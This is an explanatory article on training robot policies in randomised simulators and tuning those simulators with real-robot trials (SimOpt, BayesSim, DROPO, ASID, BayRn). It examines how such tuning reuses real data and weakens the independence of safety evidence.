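# Tuning simulators with real robot trials, and what it does to safety evidence

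## Simulators, randomised training and safety claims

A robot policy is a learned rule that maps what a robot observes, such as camera images and joint angles, to what it does next. Engineers commonly train policies in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the things around it would move, and then run them on a real robot. No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers often use domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many simulated worlds that differ in friction, mass or delay. In adaptive randomisation, they also use data from the real robot to decide which worlds to sample. This can produce better policies, but it complicates safety testing because, if the tests use the same robot, data from that robot have already shaped the policy being tested.

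### Why robots train in simulation

Practising on a real robot takes time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*. The events that matter most for safety are also the hardest to stage. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's description of its robot simulator, gives high-speed collisions and hardware malfunctions as examples. A simulated crash uses only computing time, and one graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy at OpenAI on roughly 13 thousand years of simulated experience, gathered over several months.

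A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish, simulated or real. The usual training method here is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy over many rollouts to increase its return, the sum of the numerical rewards the policy collects in a rollout. The algorithm cannot distinguish a good movement from one that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens on the real system. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in their review of the field, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, that simulators often underestimate friction, so a trained policy's motor commands may be too weak to start the real robot moving. They add that badly estimated parameters can make the real system unstable, which they consider particularly dangerous for the robot and for people.

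In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the real robot. The performance gap can be small even if the simulator is crude, as long as the policy tolerates the simulator's errors.

Some of the reality gap comes from wrong simulation parameters, the adjustable numbers in a simulator such as friction, mass, damping and delay. In principle, better measurements can correct these. The rest is structural error, which no parameter setting can fix. Aljalbout and colleagues list many possible sources, including battery voltage that drops under load and joints that wear. In OpenAI's older simulator of its robot hand, for example, the two outer joints of a finger travelled roughly the same distance on every command, whereas in the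 real hand, as in a human one, the segment nearer the palm bends first. Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, and then fitted the parameters.

### Training on a distribution of worlds

Domain randomisation means training a policy on many simulated worlds whose parameters come from a chosen probability distribution, the randomisation distribution. Write $\xi$ for one set of simulation parameters, $p(\xi)$ for the randomisation distribution and $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy. At the start of each simulated rollout the program draws a fresh $\xi$. As Muratore and colleagues set it out, training then looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

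$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big],\qquad J(\theta,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\middle|\;\theta,\xi\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the rollout and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The inner quantity $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected return in one world. The outer expectation averages it over all the worlds the distribution can produce, so a policy gains little by exploiting the quirks of a single one.

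Maximising average return can favour unsafe policies. Suppose a fast policy scores 100 in nineteen simulated worlds out of twenty and 0 in the twentieth, where the arm hits the table. Its average is 95, so training will favour it over a slower policy that scores 90 everywhere and hits nothing. *SPiDR* (2025), which proposes a method for safe transfer to real robots, constructs a more extreme example. The simulated worlds can all be arbitrarily close to the real one, yet under any randomisation distribution the policy with the best average return exceeds a limit on accumulated cost in reality. A safe action exists, but training never selects it. The example proves that this can happen, but not how often it happens with real robots.

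Somebody also has to choose $p(\xi)$, and making it too narrow or too wide causes problems. If the distribution is too narrow, the real machine falls outside it. Akkaya and colleagues trained a vision model to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube, with and without randomised images. Without randomisation, the error was 3.95 degrees on simulated images and 128.83 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.52 and 7.81 degrees. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar result for models that turn images and a written instruction into arm movements. Models trained on unvaried scenes had low success rates on the real robot, and the best results came from varying background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together.

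Too wide a distribution can make a policy less precise, because a single policy has to cope with every world in the range. If the floor might be ice, the robot will walk cautiously on carpet too. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of this loss of precision, and also that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. Some combinations make the task impossible, such as a load too heavy for the motor to lift. Akkaya and colleagues found that training from scratch took longer with wider fixed ranges. They suspect that it would never succeed on a hard enough task, because the policy would earn too little reward to learn from.

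*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measures the effect of randomisation ranges that are too narrow or too wide. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.3452 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.2651 with wide ones and 0.2013 with ranges in between. The low error with the middle ranges is unsurprising, since the team had adjusted them to suit this robot. The more useful result is that the width of the ranges considerably affected the error in forward speed but barely affected the errors in sideways speed and turning rate.

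Theory also offers little reassurance about randomising uniformly over all candidate simulators. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites an earlier bound on the performance lost in transfer under this method. The bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, and the paper attributes part of that growth to the method ignoring data already available from the real system.

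### Fixed, automatic and adaptive randomisation

Three practices have similar names, and two of them can be abbreviated to ADR. Fixed randomisation is the simplest. An engineer sets the ranges, which do not change during training. It needs no real rollouts, although engineers often measure the robot first to choose the ranges.

Automatic domain randomisation, which Akkaya and colleagues introduced for the robot hand, widens the ranges of the simulator's parameters according to how well the policy does in simulation. Each parameter has a lower and an upper boundary, and the simulator draws values evenly between them. At first both boundaries equal a value measured on the real hand, so the simulation does not vary. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a parameter at random, sets it to one of its boundaries, draws the other parameters from their ranges and records how well the policy does. Once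 it has enough results for that boundary, it averages them, then moves the boundary outward by a fixed step if the average is high or back in if it is low. By the end of training on the block-turning task described below, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The real hand is used only to set the starting values, so the method is a curriculum, a schedule of gradually harder exercises.

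Automatic randomisation worked well on the hardware. In the test, a robot hand turned a block to one target orientation after another, up to fifty in a row, with ten real trials per policy. A policy trained on hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 turns. One trained with automatic randomisation for about the same time, with otherwise the same settings, averaged 13.3. The best policy averaged 32.0, but it had trained for much longer and at larger scale, so only the 13.3 can be fairly compared with the 2.7.

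Adaptive randomisation uses data from the real system to change the randomisation distribution. SimOpt, for example, shifts the distribution until simulated rollouts resemble recorded ones. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* studies an offline variant, which fits the distribution once, to a stored set of real data, before policy training begins. In their review, Muratore and colleagues judge that policies trained on fixed distributions usually end up performing worse on the real system than policies trained on adapted ones. However, many adaptive methods have to run half-trained policies on the robot to collect their data, which takes robot time and carries some danger. Muratore and colleagues identify this as the step most likely to go wrong.

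The literature does not distinguish between widening the randomisation ranges as the policy becomes more competent and tuning them with real rollouts. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which borrows randomisation for training software agents, groups both under "adaptive variants". The difference matters for a safety argument because tuning with real rollouts uses up some of the real evidence, while widening the ranges in simulation leaves later real trials untouched, however long it goes on.

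### What a safety claim contains

Gao and colleagues describe safety as keeping risks within stated limits. A checkable safety claim has to specify a system, the operating conditions, a limit, a failure probability and a confidence level. A hypothetical claim is that this arm, with this gripper, moving boxes of up to two kilograms on a dry bench, exceeds a contact force of 100 newtons in fewer than 1 rollout in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. The failure probability is the chance that the policy breaks the limit in one rollout under those conditions. A confidence level of 95 per cent means that the procedure used to calculate the bound gives a false one at most one time in twenty. Some claims instead bound expected harm, such as the limit on accumulated cost in *SPiDR*. Safety evidence is any results offered to support either kind of claim.

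Such claims take many trials to support with real robots alone. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the arm's failure probability is below 1 per cent takes 299 independent rollouts without a failure. Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten trials. Ten rollouts without a failure would only show, at the same confidence, that the failure probability is below about 26 per cent. Simulated rollouts take very little effort by comparison, so it is tempting to count them as evidence.

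Simulation therefore enters a safety claim in two ways. It may be used only for training, with real trials as the evidence for the claim. The simulator can then be badly wrong without making the claim false, because the trials measure the trained policy directly. Even training with gravity set to 14 metres per second squared would not invalidate the claim. When simulated rollouts are part of the evidence, however, every error in the simulator carries over into the estimated failure probability. For example, a failure rate averaged over gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared is not an estimate of the failure rate under Earth's gravity, which is about 9.8.

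The block-turning results show how misleading a simulated score can be. In simulation, the policy trained on hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 turns and the one trained with automatic randomisation averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the first policy scored only 2.7 and the second 13.3. This is partly because Akkaya and colleagues ran both simulated evaluations on the hand-chosen distribution, which the first policy had trained on.

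### One machine in three roles

A real robot can supply the tuning data, be the machine on which the policy is deployed, or serve as the test system, meaning the particular machine and set-up used for the safety tests. A manufacturer with a fleet might use a different robot for each role, but a laboratory with one robot has to use it for all three. Common practice also tends to combine these roles. The general recipe in the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues ends with evaluating the policy in the target environment, then adjusting the simulation parameters based on its real performance and retraining, so each repetition turns a test result into tuning data.

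There is a reasonable case for using one machine in all three roles. If the policy will only ever run on this arm, a simulator fitted to this arm is the relevant one, and the safety claim only needs to cover this arm. The objection is that the policy may overfit. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) raises this objection to learning simulation parameters from the target system, and its own method changes how simulated worlds are sampled without using any data from that system. A policy tuned until it does well in the tests may do well in little else, even on the same machine a month later. The machine itself may also change. When the OpenAI team ran an old block-turning policy on its rebuilt set-up, the average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0, and they presume that changes to the set-up caused the drop.

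Calibration and validation need to be clearly distinguished when both must use the same hardware. Calibration is adjusting simulation parameters so that the simulator agrees better with real measurements. For the robot hand, Akkaya and colleagues sent identical commands to the real and simulated fingers and minimised the difference in joint positions. Validation is checking how well a simulator represents reality for a stated use, and rules for accepting simulation evidence mostly concern this check. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues gives two measures that can be used for validation. Replay error is the average squared distance between simulated and recorded states when recorded real actions are fed into the simulator. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient compares simulated and real scores across several policies, and a value near 1 means that the simulator predicts which policies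 will do better.

Once someone tunes a simulator to score better on either measure, that measure no longer validates the simulator. Muratore and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced the correlation coefficient, working on robot navigation, also searched over simulation parameters to raise it. After such a search, a high coefficient on the same policies shows that the calibration succeeded, but not that the simulator can predict the score of a new policy. Testing that requires running a new policy on the real robot.

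The corresponding safeguard for the policy itself is to test it in fresh trials, meaning real rollouts that played no part in tuning the simulator, training the policy or choosing between policies. The last condition is the easiest to miss. Akkaya and colleagues ran seven policies on the real hand, ten trials each. Anyone who picks the best policy from those trials and then quotes its 32.0 turns as the performance to expect is using the same ten rollouts for both selection and evaluation. That figure is likely to be too high, because the policy may have won partly by luck.

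## Robot trials that tune the simulator to match recorded behaviour

Some methods record real rollouts and then adjust the simulator's randomisation distribution until simulated rollouts resemble the recordings. This does not require measuring how well the real robot performed its task, whereas tuning the simulator for real task success does. The methods differ in when they record the rollouts and how they turn the recordings into a distribution.

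### Re-fitting between rounds of training

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced SimOpt, which alternates between training a policy and correcting the simulator. It starts from a Gaussian distribution over the simulation parameters, with a mean for each parameter and a covariance matrix, which records how widely each parameter is spread and how the parameters vary together. Each iteration has five steps:

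1. Train a policy in simulated worlds drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run that policy on the real robot and record observations, such as joint angles and the position of the object.
3. Draw many sets of simulation parameters from the current distribution and run the same policy in each of those worlds.
4. Score each simulated rollout by its discrepancy from the real recording.
5. Shift the Gaussian towards the parameter sets with a low discrepancy, but not too far from where it was.

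Write $\phi$ for the means and covariances of the randomisation distribution $p_\phi$, $\tau_\xi$ for the observations in a simulated rollout with parameters $\xi$, and $\tau_{\text{real}}$ for the real ones. Ideally, the method would find the distribution that minimises the expected discrepancy $D$ for a policy trained on that same distribution. That would take a new policy and new real rollouts for every candidate $\phi$. SimOpt instead keeps the policy $\pi_i$ from the current iteration fixed while it looks for the next distribution:

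$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\phi_{i+1}}\,\|\,p_{\phi_i}\big)\le\epsilon .$$

The discrepancy $D$ sums the absolute and squared differences between simulated and real observations over the whole rollout, after smoothing so that a small difference in timing does not count as a large error. Some observations count more than others; in the peg task described below, the peg's position had a weight of 1.0 and the joint angles 0.05.

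The constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(\xi)\,\log\frac{p(\xi)}{q(\xi)}\,d\xi .$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $p$ puts more probability where $q$ had little. For two Gaussians over one parameter with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $m$ apart, it equals $m^2/2\sigma^2$. The peg task used a limit of 1.0, so if a single parameter moved and its spread stayed the same, its mean could shift by about 1.4 standard deviations in one update. The limit is needed because the simulated rollouts use a policy trained in the old simulated worlds. In very different worlds that policy may behave erratically, which would make its discrepancy scores unreliable.

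Chebotar and colleagues tested SimOpt on two real tasks. In the first, an ABB Yumi arm held a peg on a soft rope and had to swing it into a hole tilted at 45 degrees. Each iteration involved about seven minutes of training, three real rollouts and three updates to the distribution, with 9,600 simulated samples per update. The first policy missed the hole. After one iteration, the peg came much closer but did not go in. After two iterations, which used six real rollouts in total, the policy succeeded in 90 per cent of 20 trials.

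In the second task, a Franka Panda arm had to open a cabinet drawer. Before tuning, the arm reached the handle but tilted its gripper, so one finger pushed too hard on the handle from below and the gripper began to open. After one iteration of tuning, which used three real rollouts and 20 updates, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

Those are good results for so little robot time. The 20 trials in each task came after the tuning, and Chebotar and colleagues describe no further use of them, so they appear to be fresh. The results are weaker evidence that tuning made the difference, because the paper describes how the untuned policies failed but gives no success count for them, and it compares SimOpt with fixed randomisation only in simulation. In that comparison, the cabinet's sideways position varied at random. The policy learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was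 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it reached the handle and failed to pull the drawer open. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and moved it to a cabinet 15 centimetres away in three iterations, and to one 22 centimetres away in five.

Each policy was tested only on the arm and objects that had supplied its tuning data. When the paper's summary says that the policies transfer to "different robots", it means one robot for each task.

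### Fitting to recordings made once

SimOpt needs new robot runs in every iteration, whereas offline methods use recordings made in advance. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (2022) compares the two approaches.

Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, treat the problem as one of Bayesian inference. An engineer starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what is known about the parameters before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then turns the prior $p(\xi)$ and a real recording $x^r$ into a posterior, the distribution that expresses what is known afterwards:

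$$p(\xi\mid x^r)\;\propto\;p(x^r\mid\xi)\,p(\xi).$$

The likelihood $p(x^r\mid\xi)$, the probability of the recording under given parameters, is hard to compute. A simulator can produce rollouts for any $\xi$, but it usually has no formula for how probable a particular rollout was. BayesSim avoids the need for this formula by training a model on simulated examples. It draws many parameter sets, simulates a rollout with each, and reduces every rollout to a short list of statistics, such as the average change in each state variable and how those changes line up with the robot's actions. The model learns to predict a distribution over the parameters from these statistics, expressed as a weighted sum of several Gaussians. Given the statistics of the real recording, it outputs the estimated posterior, which needs a correction if the training examples came from a distribution other than the prior.

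Using several Gaussians matters when different parameter settings explain the same recording. Ramos and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. From 1,000 simulations and ten recorded trajectories, BayesSim inferred that the pole might be either long and light or short and heavy. A single Gaussian covering both explanations would also assign probability to the implausible values between them.

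BayesSim generally did well in the paper's tests. In one, a simulated arm slid a puck across a table, and the friction could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0. The BayesSim posterior typically put about ten times as much probability density on the true value as a uniform prior would, compared with about two and a half times for the simplest older method. But another existing method did clearly better at estimating the mass of one link of a simulated two-link pendulum.

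Ramos and colleagues also trained policies on the results. A policy trained on the uniform prior pushed a puck well, because the arm could correct its mistakes along the way, but it did very badly at sliding the puck, where the arm usually had only one attempt. Training on the posterior gave higher rewards near the true friction. The "real" recordings in all these tests came from the simulator, run with parameter values hidden from the method. The true values were therefore always among the candidates and the simulator had no structural error, so the tests measure how well BayesSim recovers parameters but not how well it works on a real machine.

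Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, fit a distribution to a fixed set of recordings in a different way. Their method can use recordings in which a person guided the arm by hand, because it does not need the policy that produced the data. For every recorded moment, it sets the simulator to the recorded state $s_t$, applies the recorded action under many sampled parameter sets, and looks at the cloud of next states that results. It summarises the cloud by a mean $\bar{s}^{\phi}_{t+1}$ and a covariance $\Sigma^{\phi}_{t+1}$, and asks how likely the real next state would be under a Gaussian with those values. Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood of the recording is

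$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\tfrac12\sum_t\Big[\log\det\Sigma^{\phi}_{t+1}+\big(s_{t+1}-\bar{s}^{\phi}_{t+1}\big)^{\!\top}\big(\Sigma^{\phi}_{t+1}\big)^{-1}\big(s_{t+1}-\bar{s}^{\phi}_{t+1}\big)\Big].$$

An optimiser then adjusts the mean and spread of each simulation parameter to maximise $\mathcal{L}$. The first term penalises a large cloud, which favours a narrow distribution, while the second penalises real states far outside the cloud, which favours a wide one.

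Squared error has no such balance. Suppose that a friction of 0.3 gives a squared error of 2 on the recording and a friction of 0.4 gives 3. The average error of any distribution over the two values is between 2 and 3, and it is lowest when all the probability is on 0.3. Tiboni and colleagues prove the general version of this argument. They also found that DROID, an earlier offline method based on squared error, kept converging to single values in practice. They exempt the original SimOpt from the criticism because it compares real and simulated runs of a policy trained on the distribution being tuned, and a policy trained on a single value would usually transfer badly and produce a large discrepancy.

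DROPO still needs one setting chosen by hand, a small number $\epsilon$ added to the covariance to represent measurement noise. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the distribution over physical parameters widens to account for the noise, and if it is too large, the method treats every unexplained difference as noise and the distribution shrinks towards a point.

In the first of their two real tasks, Tiboni and colleagues had a Kuka arm hit an ice-hockey puck across a whiteboard towards a target. They fitted 18 parameters to five random 7.5-second shots. Policies trained with DROPO and DROID both landed the puck much closer to the target than policies trained on uniform ranges, with no significant difference between the two. In the second, harder task, a Franka Panda arm had to push a box that held steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other, so its centre of mass was off to one side. The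 only tuning data was one recording of about 13 seconds, made by guiding the arm by hand. In five rollouts per policy for each random seed, policies trained with DROPO beat those trained with DROID, BayesSim or uniform ranges, and pushed the box as close as 2 centimetres to the target.

Tiboni and colleagues attribute this to combining an accurate fit with a suitable amount of randomisation. For the box, the randomisation seems to have contributed little. The fitted mass had a mean of 1.065 kilograms and a standard deviation of about 0.13 grams, and the other parameters had similarly tiny spreads. Training on that distribution is practically training on one box, so DROPO's advantage over DROID may come mainly from finding different means. The simulated experiments give better evidence that a wider distribution helps. When the recordings came from simulated boxes whose properties varied between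 rollouts, DROPO recovered a wider distribution, and policies trained on it clearly outperformed those trained on DROID's single values. Even the untuned uniform ranges did better than DROID there.

BayesSim did badly with the real box. One version put the centre of mass more than 20 centimetres from the middle in each direction, far outside the box. Tiboni and colleagues think the real recording was too unlike the simulated ones used to train the model. The comparison is a little unfair, since BayesSim is designed for recordings from a known policy and the hand-guided arm had no policy. It still shows that an inference method can do well on simulated "reality" and then produce an impossible answer from a real recording.

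### Choosing the motion and moving the limits

No fitting method can recover a property that the recording contains no information about. Tiboni and colleagues point out that nobody can infer the friction of an object that never moves. In their simulated test, the arm pushed a box mostly away from itself, and the largest error was in the estimate of sideways friction.

Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, address this by training a separate policy solely to produce an informative recording. In their example, an arm must hit a ball of unknown mass to a particular place. A policy trained without knowing the mass will almost certainly miss. But almost any contact between the arm and the ball reveals the mass, and making contact takes much less precision than getting the ball to the target.

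They measure how informative a motion is by its Fisher information. Let $f_\xi(s,a)$ be the next state that the simulator predicts from state $s$ and action $a$ under parameters $\xi$, and suppose that the actual next state differs from it by random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The Fisher information of an exploration policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}(\xi,\pi)=\frac{1}{\sigma^{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h}\nabla_{\xi}f_\xi(s_h,a_h)\,\nabla_{\xi}f_\xi(s_h,a_h)^{\top}\Big].$$

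The Fisher information $\mathcal{I}$ is large when the policy visits states where a small change in the parameters would noticeably change what happens next. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, implies that no unbiased estimate from $T$ recordings can have an expected squared error below $\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal{I}^{-1})/T$, where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. ASID therefore trains the exploration policy in simulation to make $\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal{I}^{-1})$ small. Because the true parameters are still unknown, it averages this quantity over a randomisation distribution. The robot then runs the exploration policy, the method fits the simulator to the recording, and a second policy learns the actual task in the fitted simulator.

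Memmel and colleagues report that ASID identified the unknown parameters and produced a successful policy in all four of their tasks, which included balancing a rod and playing shuffleboard. It typically needed one episode of real data. The mathematics assumes that the simulator has no structural error, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the real dynamics exactly. If this assumption fails, a more informative motion still makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate settles on whichever wrong simulator fits that motion best, and the Cramér–Rao bound does not measure the resulting error.

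Posterior inference also depends on the range of values allowed for each parameter. In *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real*, Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2025) find that when the true value lies outside that range, the posterior concentrates near the closest limit and can look very certain while being wrong. In their simulated tests, setting a bad range for two parameters also made the estimates of others less accurate, even though the ranges for those others were fine. Starting with a very wide range causes a different problem, because many extreme settings make the simulation break down and yield no useful data.

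Their solution is to run BayesSim repeatedly and use each posterior to adjust the limits for the next run. They tried three rules. EDGE adds up the posterior probability near each limit and moves the limit outwards if the total passes a threshold. MODE checks whether the centres of the Gaussians are drifting towards a limit, and CENTRE shifts the whole range to centre it on the posterior. On a standard simulated predator-prey model, EDGE came closest to the true values overall, while MODE did almost as badly as leaving a wrong range in place.

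Kamaras and colleagues then used EDGE with a Franka Panda arm that had to use a soft silicone strip to whip the top cube off a stack of six. They made four strips of different lengths and stiffnesses. For each strip, EDGE inferred the length and stiffness from one real rollout and 15 rounds of 100 new simulated rollouts each. The initial stiffness range was 1,000 to 50,000 pascals, and EDGE could extend it up to 500,000.

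For each of four real strips, Kamaras and colleagues trained one policy with EDGE and one with ordinary BayesSim. They also trained one policy on the full uniform range and one on its middle values. They ran each of the ten policies four times on each strip, for a total of 160 real rollouts. They conclude that EDGE improved performance on three of the four strips. On the fourth, a short and very soft strip that the original range already covered well, the EDGE policy did worse than the one from ordinary BayesSim.

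### Are the fitted values physical?

A simulator can reproduce a recording with the wrong physics, because a wrong value for one parameter can make up for an error elsewhere. Some of the tuned values in the tables of SimOpt's appendix may be wrong in this way. In the drawer task, the mean friction of the drawer handle rose from 0.001, which is almost no friction, to 2.13, three initial standard deviations away. The damping of the drawer's joint fell from 2.0 to 0.81. In the peg task, the damping of the rope's bending rose from 0.01 to 0.49.

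Some of this change is probably a real correction. A drawer handle has friction, and 0.001 looks more like a placeholder than a measurement. But 2.13 would be high for a coefficient of friction between most dry materials, and the table gives no units. Some other entries, such as a joint compliance of −6.0, cannot be physical quantities as written, so the simulator may well use a transformed scale. Chebotar and colleagues give no separate measurement of the handle to check the value against, and they do not claim to have identified the true physics. They note that in the peg task, more damping can offset too much compliance in the robot's joints.

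According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators commonly treat contact as happening at single points and simplify the laws of friction to save computing time, while real materials deform under pressure and real friction changes with speed. The best-fitting friction coefficient in such a simulator is the one that makes the simplified contact move most like the real one, so it also compensates for these simplifications.

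DROPO tested this kind of compensation deliberately on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The robot's torso was made 1 kilogram too light in the training simulator, and the method could adjust only the masses of the other three body parts. It made two of them too heavy and one too light, and gave all three a wide spread of possible values. Policies trained on these wrong masses did almost as well in the correct simulator as policies trained there directly, so wrong masses can be adequate for getting a robot to hop.

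The result for the real box was similar. DROPO and DROID used the same 13-second recording but placed the centre of mass on opposite sides of the middle along one axis, at +1.2 and −2.8 centimetres. Along the other axis, DROPO's value was at the limit of its search range. EDGE was designed for this warning sign, which means that the best fit may lie beyond the limit.

The silicone strips allow a direct check because their lengths are known. The longest strip measures 290 millimetres, which is inside the initial range of 195 to 305. Ordinary BayesSim's results nevertheless suggested that its length was above the upper limit, so EDGE extended the range. The pile-up at the limit must have come from some other mismatch that made a longer simulated strip look more like the real one.

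The strip's density may be part of the explanation. During policy training, the simulator drew densities between 50 and 100 kilograms per cubic metre. The real strips have densities of roughly 950 to 1,050, calculated from the masses and dimensions that Kamaras and colleagues give, so the simulated strips were about ten to twenty times too light. How a strip bends and swings depends largely on the ratio of its stiffness to its density, so a simulated strip that is much too light can still move realistically if it is also much too soft. Kamaras and colleagues mention the assumed density as one reason a policy tuned for one strip worked better on another.

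Such compensation becomes a problem for safety evidence when someone uses the tuned simulator to estimate a quantity that the tuning never compared with reality. SimOpt's discrepancy function compares positions and joint angles but not forces. A parameter setting could therefore reproduce the drawer handle's path and still give the wrong contact force, which was the subject of the hypothetical safety claim in the previous section. Similarly, a strip with a tenth of the mass has a tenth of the momentum at the same speed, so a simulator that matched the whipping motion very well could still badly underestimate how hard the strip hits.

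### How many trials, and on which machine

The hardware experiments used very little tuning data and tested mostly on the set-up that had supplied it.

| Experiment | Real tuning rollouts | Real test trials | Test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebotar and colleagues, peg | 6 | 20 | Same arm and objects |
| Chebotar and colleagues, drawer | 3 | 20 | Same arm and cabinet |
| Tiboni and colleagues, box | 1, of about 13 seconds | 5 per policy and seed | Same arm and box |
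| Kamaras and colleagues, strips | 1 per inference run | 160 across ten policies | Same arm, with each policy tried on all four strips |

ASID follows the same pattern. The robot explores an environment once and then carries out the task there. The original BayesSim paper includes no hardware trials.

The small numbers in the second column don't include all the real data used. Kamaras and colleagues used a single tuning rollout per inference run, but they also adjusted the real arm's controller until 16 real steps matched 16 simulated ones, and used some real images and rollouts to train the vision system that tracks the strip and the cubes. This doesn't make the results worse, but anyone who wanted to keep the test data separate would have to keep track of all this data.

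Success rates from these trials help show whether tuning can get a policy working on a particular bench, but they give little information about rare failures. Even the drawer's 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure probability of almost 14 per cent. The 160 rollouts with the strips include only four for each combination of policy and strip.

The trials also measured task performance rather than safety. A peg that ends up in the hole counts as a success however hard it hit the box on the way. Kamaras and colleagues set a safety limit that ended any rollout in which the robot's hand left a permitted area, but they gave each violation a reward of −1 instead of reporting how often violations happened. Their automatic reward was also sometimes unreliable. One policy earned the best possible reward in two of four rollouts on the longest strip, but when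 the researchers looked at what the arm had done, they judged its behaviour useful in only one.

None of the experiments in the table moved a tuned policy to a second arm of the same model. Small differences between units could matter, since the OpenAI hand performed much worse after the team rebuilt its set-up. The closest evidence comes from swapping the silicone strips. The EDGE policy tuned for the longest strip moved that strip too slowly to affect the top cubes fully within the 16 steps allowed, and was most useful on a shorter and stiffer one. It did not transfer at all to the short, very soft strip, where the corresponding policy from ordinary BayesSim still partly worked. Even so, Kamaras and colleagues argue that policies specialised for one object are more predictable and easier to certify for high-stakes work.

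## Robot trials that tune the simulator for success on the real task

SimOpt and the other methods in the previous section score a simulator by how well it reproduces a recording. A second family of methods scores it by how well the policies trained in it perform on the real robot. An engineer trains a policy on a randomisation distribution, runs it on the robot, and uses the return it earns there to choose the next distribution. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) argued early on for this more direct approach in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, because the aim is a policy that works on the real system, and matching simulated to real behaviour is "only a proxy measure" of that.

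The problem has two levels. With $\phi$ for the settings of the randomisation distribution and $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, as before, it is

$$\phi^{*}=\arg\max_{\phi}\;J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^{*}(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^{*}(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

The expression on the right is ordinary domain randomisation. The one on the left selects the distribution whose policy achieves the highest real return, $J_{\text{real}}$. Neither expression compares simulated motion with real motion.

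Vuong and colleagues tested the idea using a second simulator in place of the real robot. Compared with an untuned starting distribution, tuning the distribution raised the return of a simulated hopping robot by 102 per cent on average, and that of a simulated walking robot by 80 per cent.

### BayRn: searching with few real trials

Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, applied the idea to real robots with a method called BayRn. Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of a function that has no known formula and takes a lot of work to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the few values measured so far and uses the model to decide where to measure next. In BayRn, the function maps $\phi$ to the real return, and the model is a Gaussian process, which estimates the return for every $\phi$ and gives an uncertainty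 for each estimate. The uncertainty grows with distance from the distributions already tried.

BayRn chooses the next distribution by its expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;f(\phi)-f_{\text{best}}\big)\big],$$

where $f(\phi)$ is the uncertain return under the model and $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best return so far. This quantity is large where the guess is high, but also where the model is very unsure, so the search doesn't stay in one corner.

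The search starts with five random distributions and tries up to 15 more. Each policy gets five real rollouts, so a full search uses 100. It stops early if the average real return passes a success threshold, and then trains one last policy on the distribution the model rates highest.

The first hardware task used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pole hanging freely from its end. The policy had to swing the pole upright and balance it. In the second task, a Barrett WAM arm had to swing a ball on a 30-centimetre string into a cup about twice as wide as the ball. The policy's only input was the elapsed time, so it could not correct a swing that went wrong. After each rollout, an operator typed in a score of 1 for a ball in the cup, 0.5 for a ball that hit the rim and 0 for anything else. SimOpt could not run on this task because there were no recorded observations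 to match, but BayRn needs only the score from each rollout.

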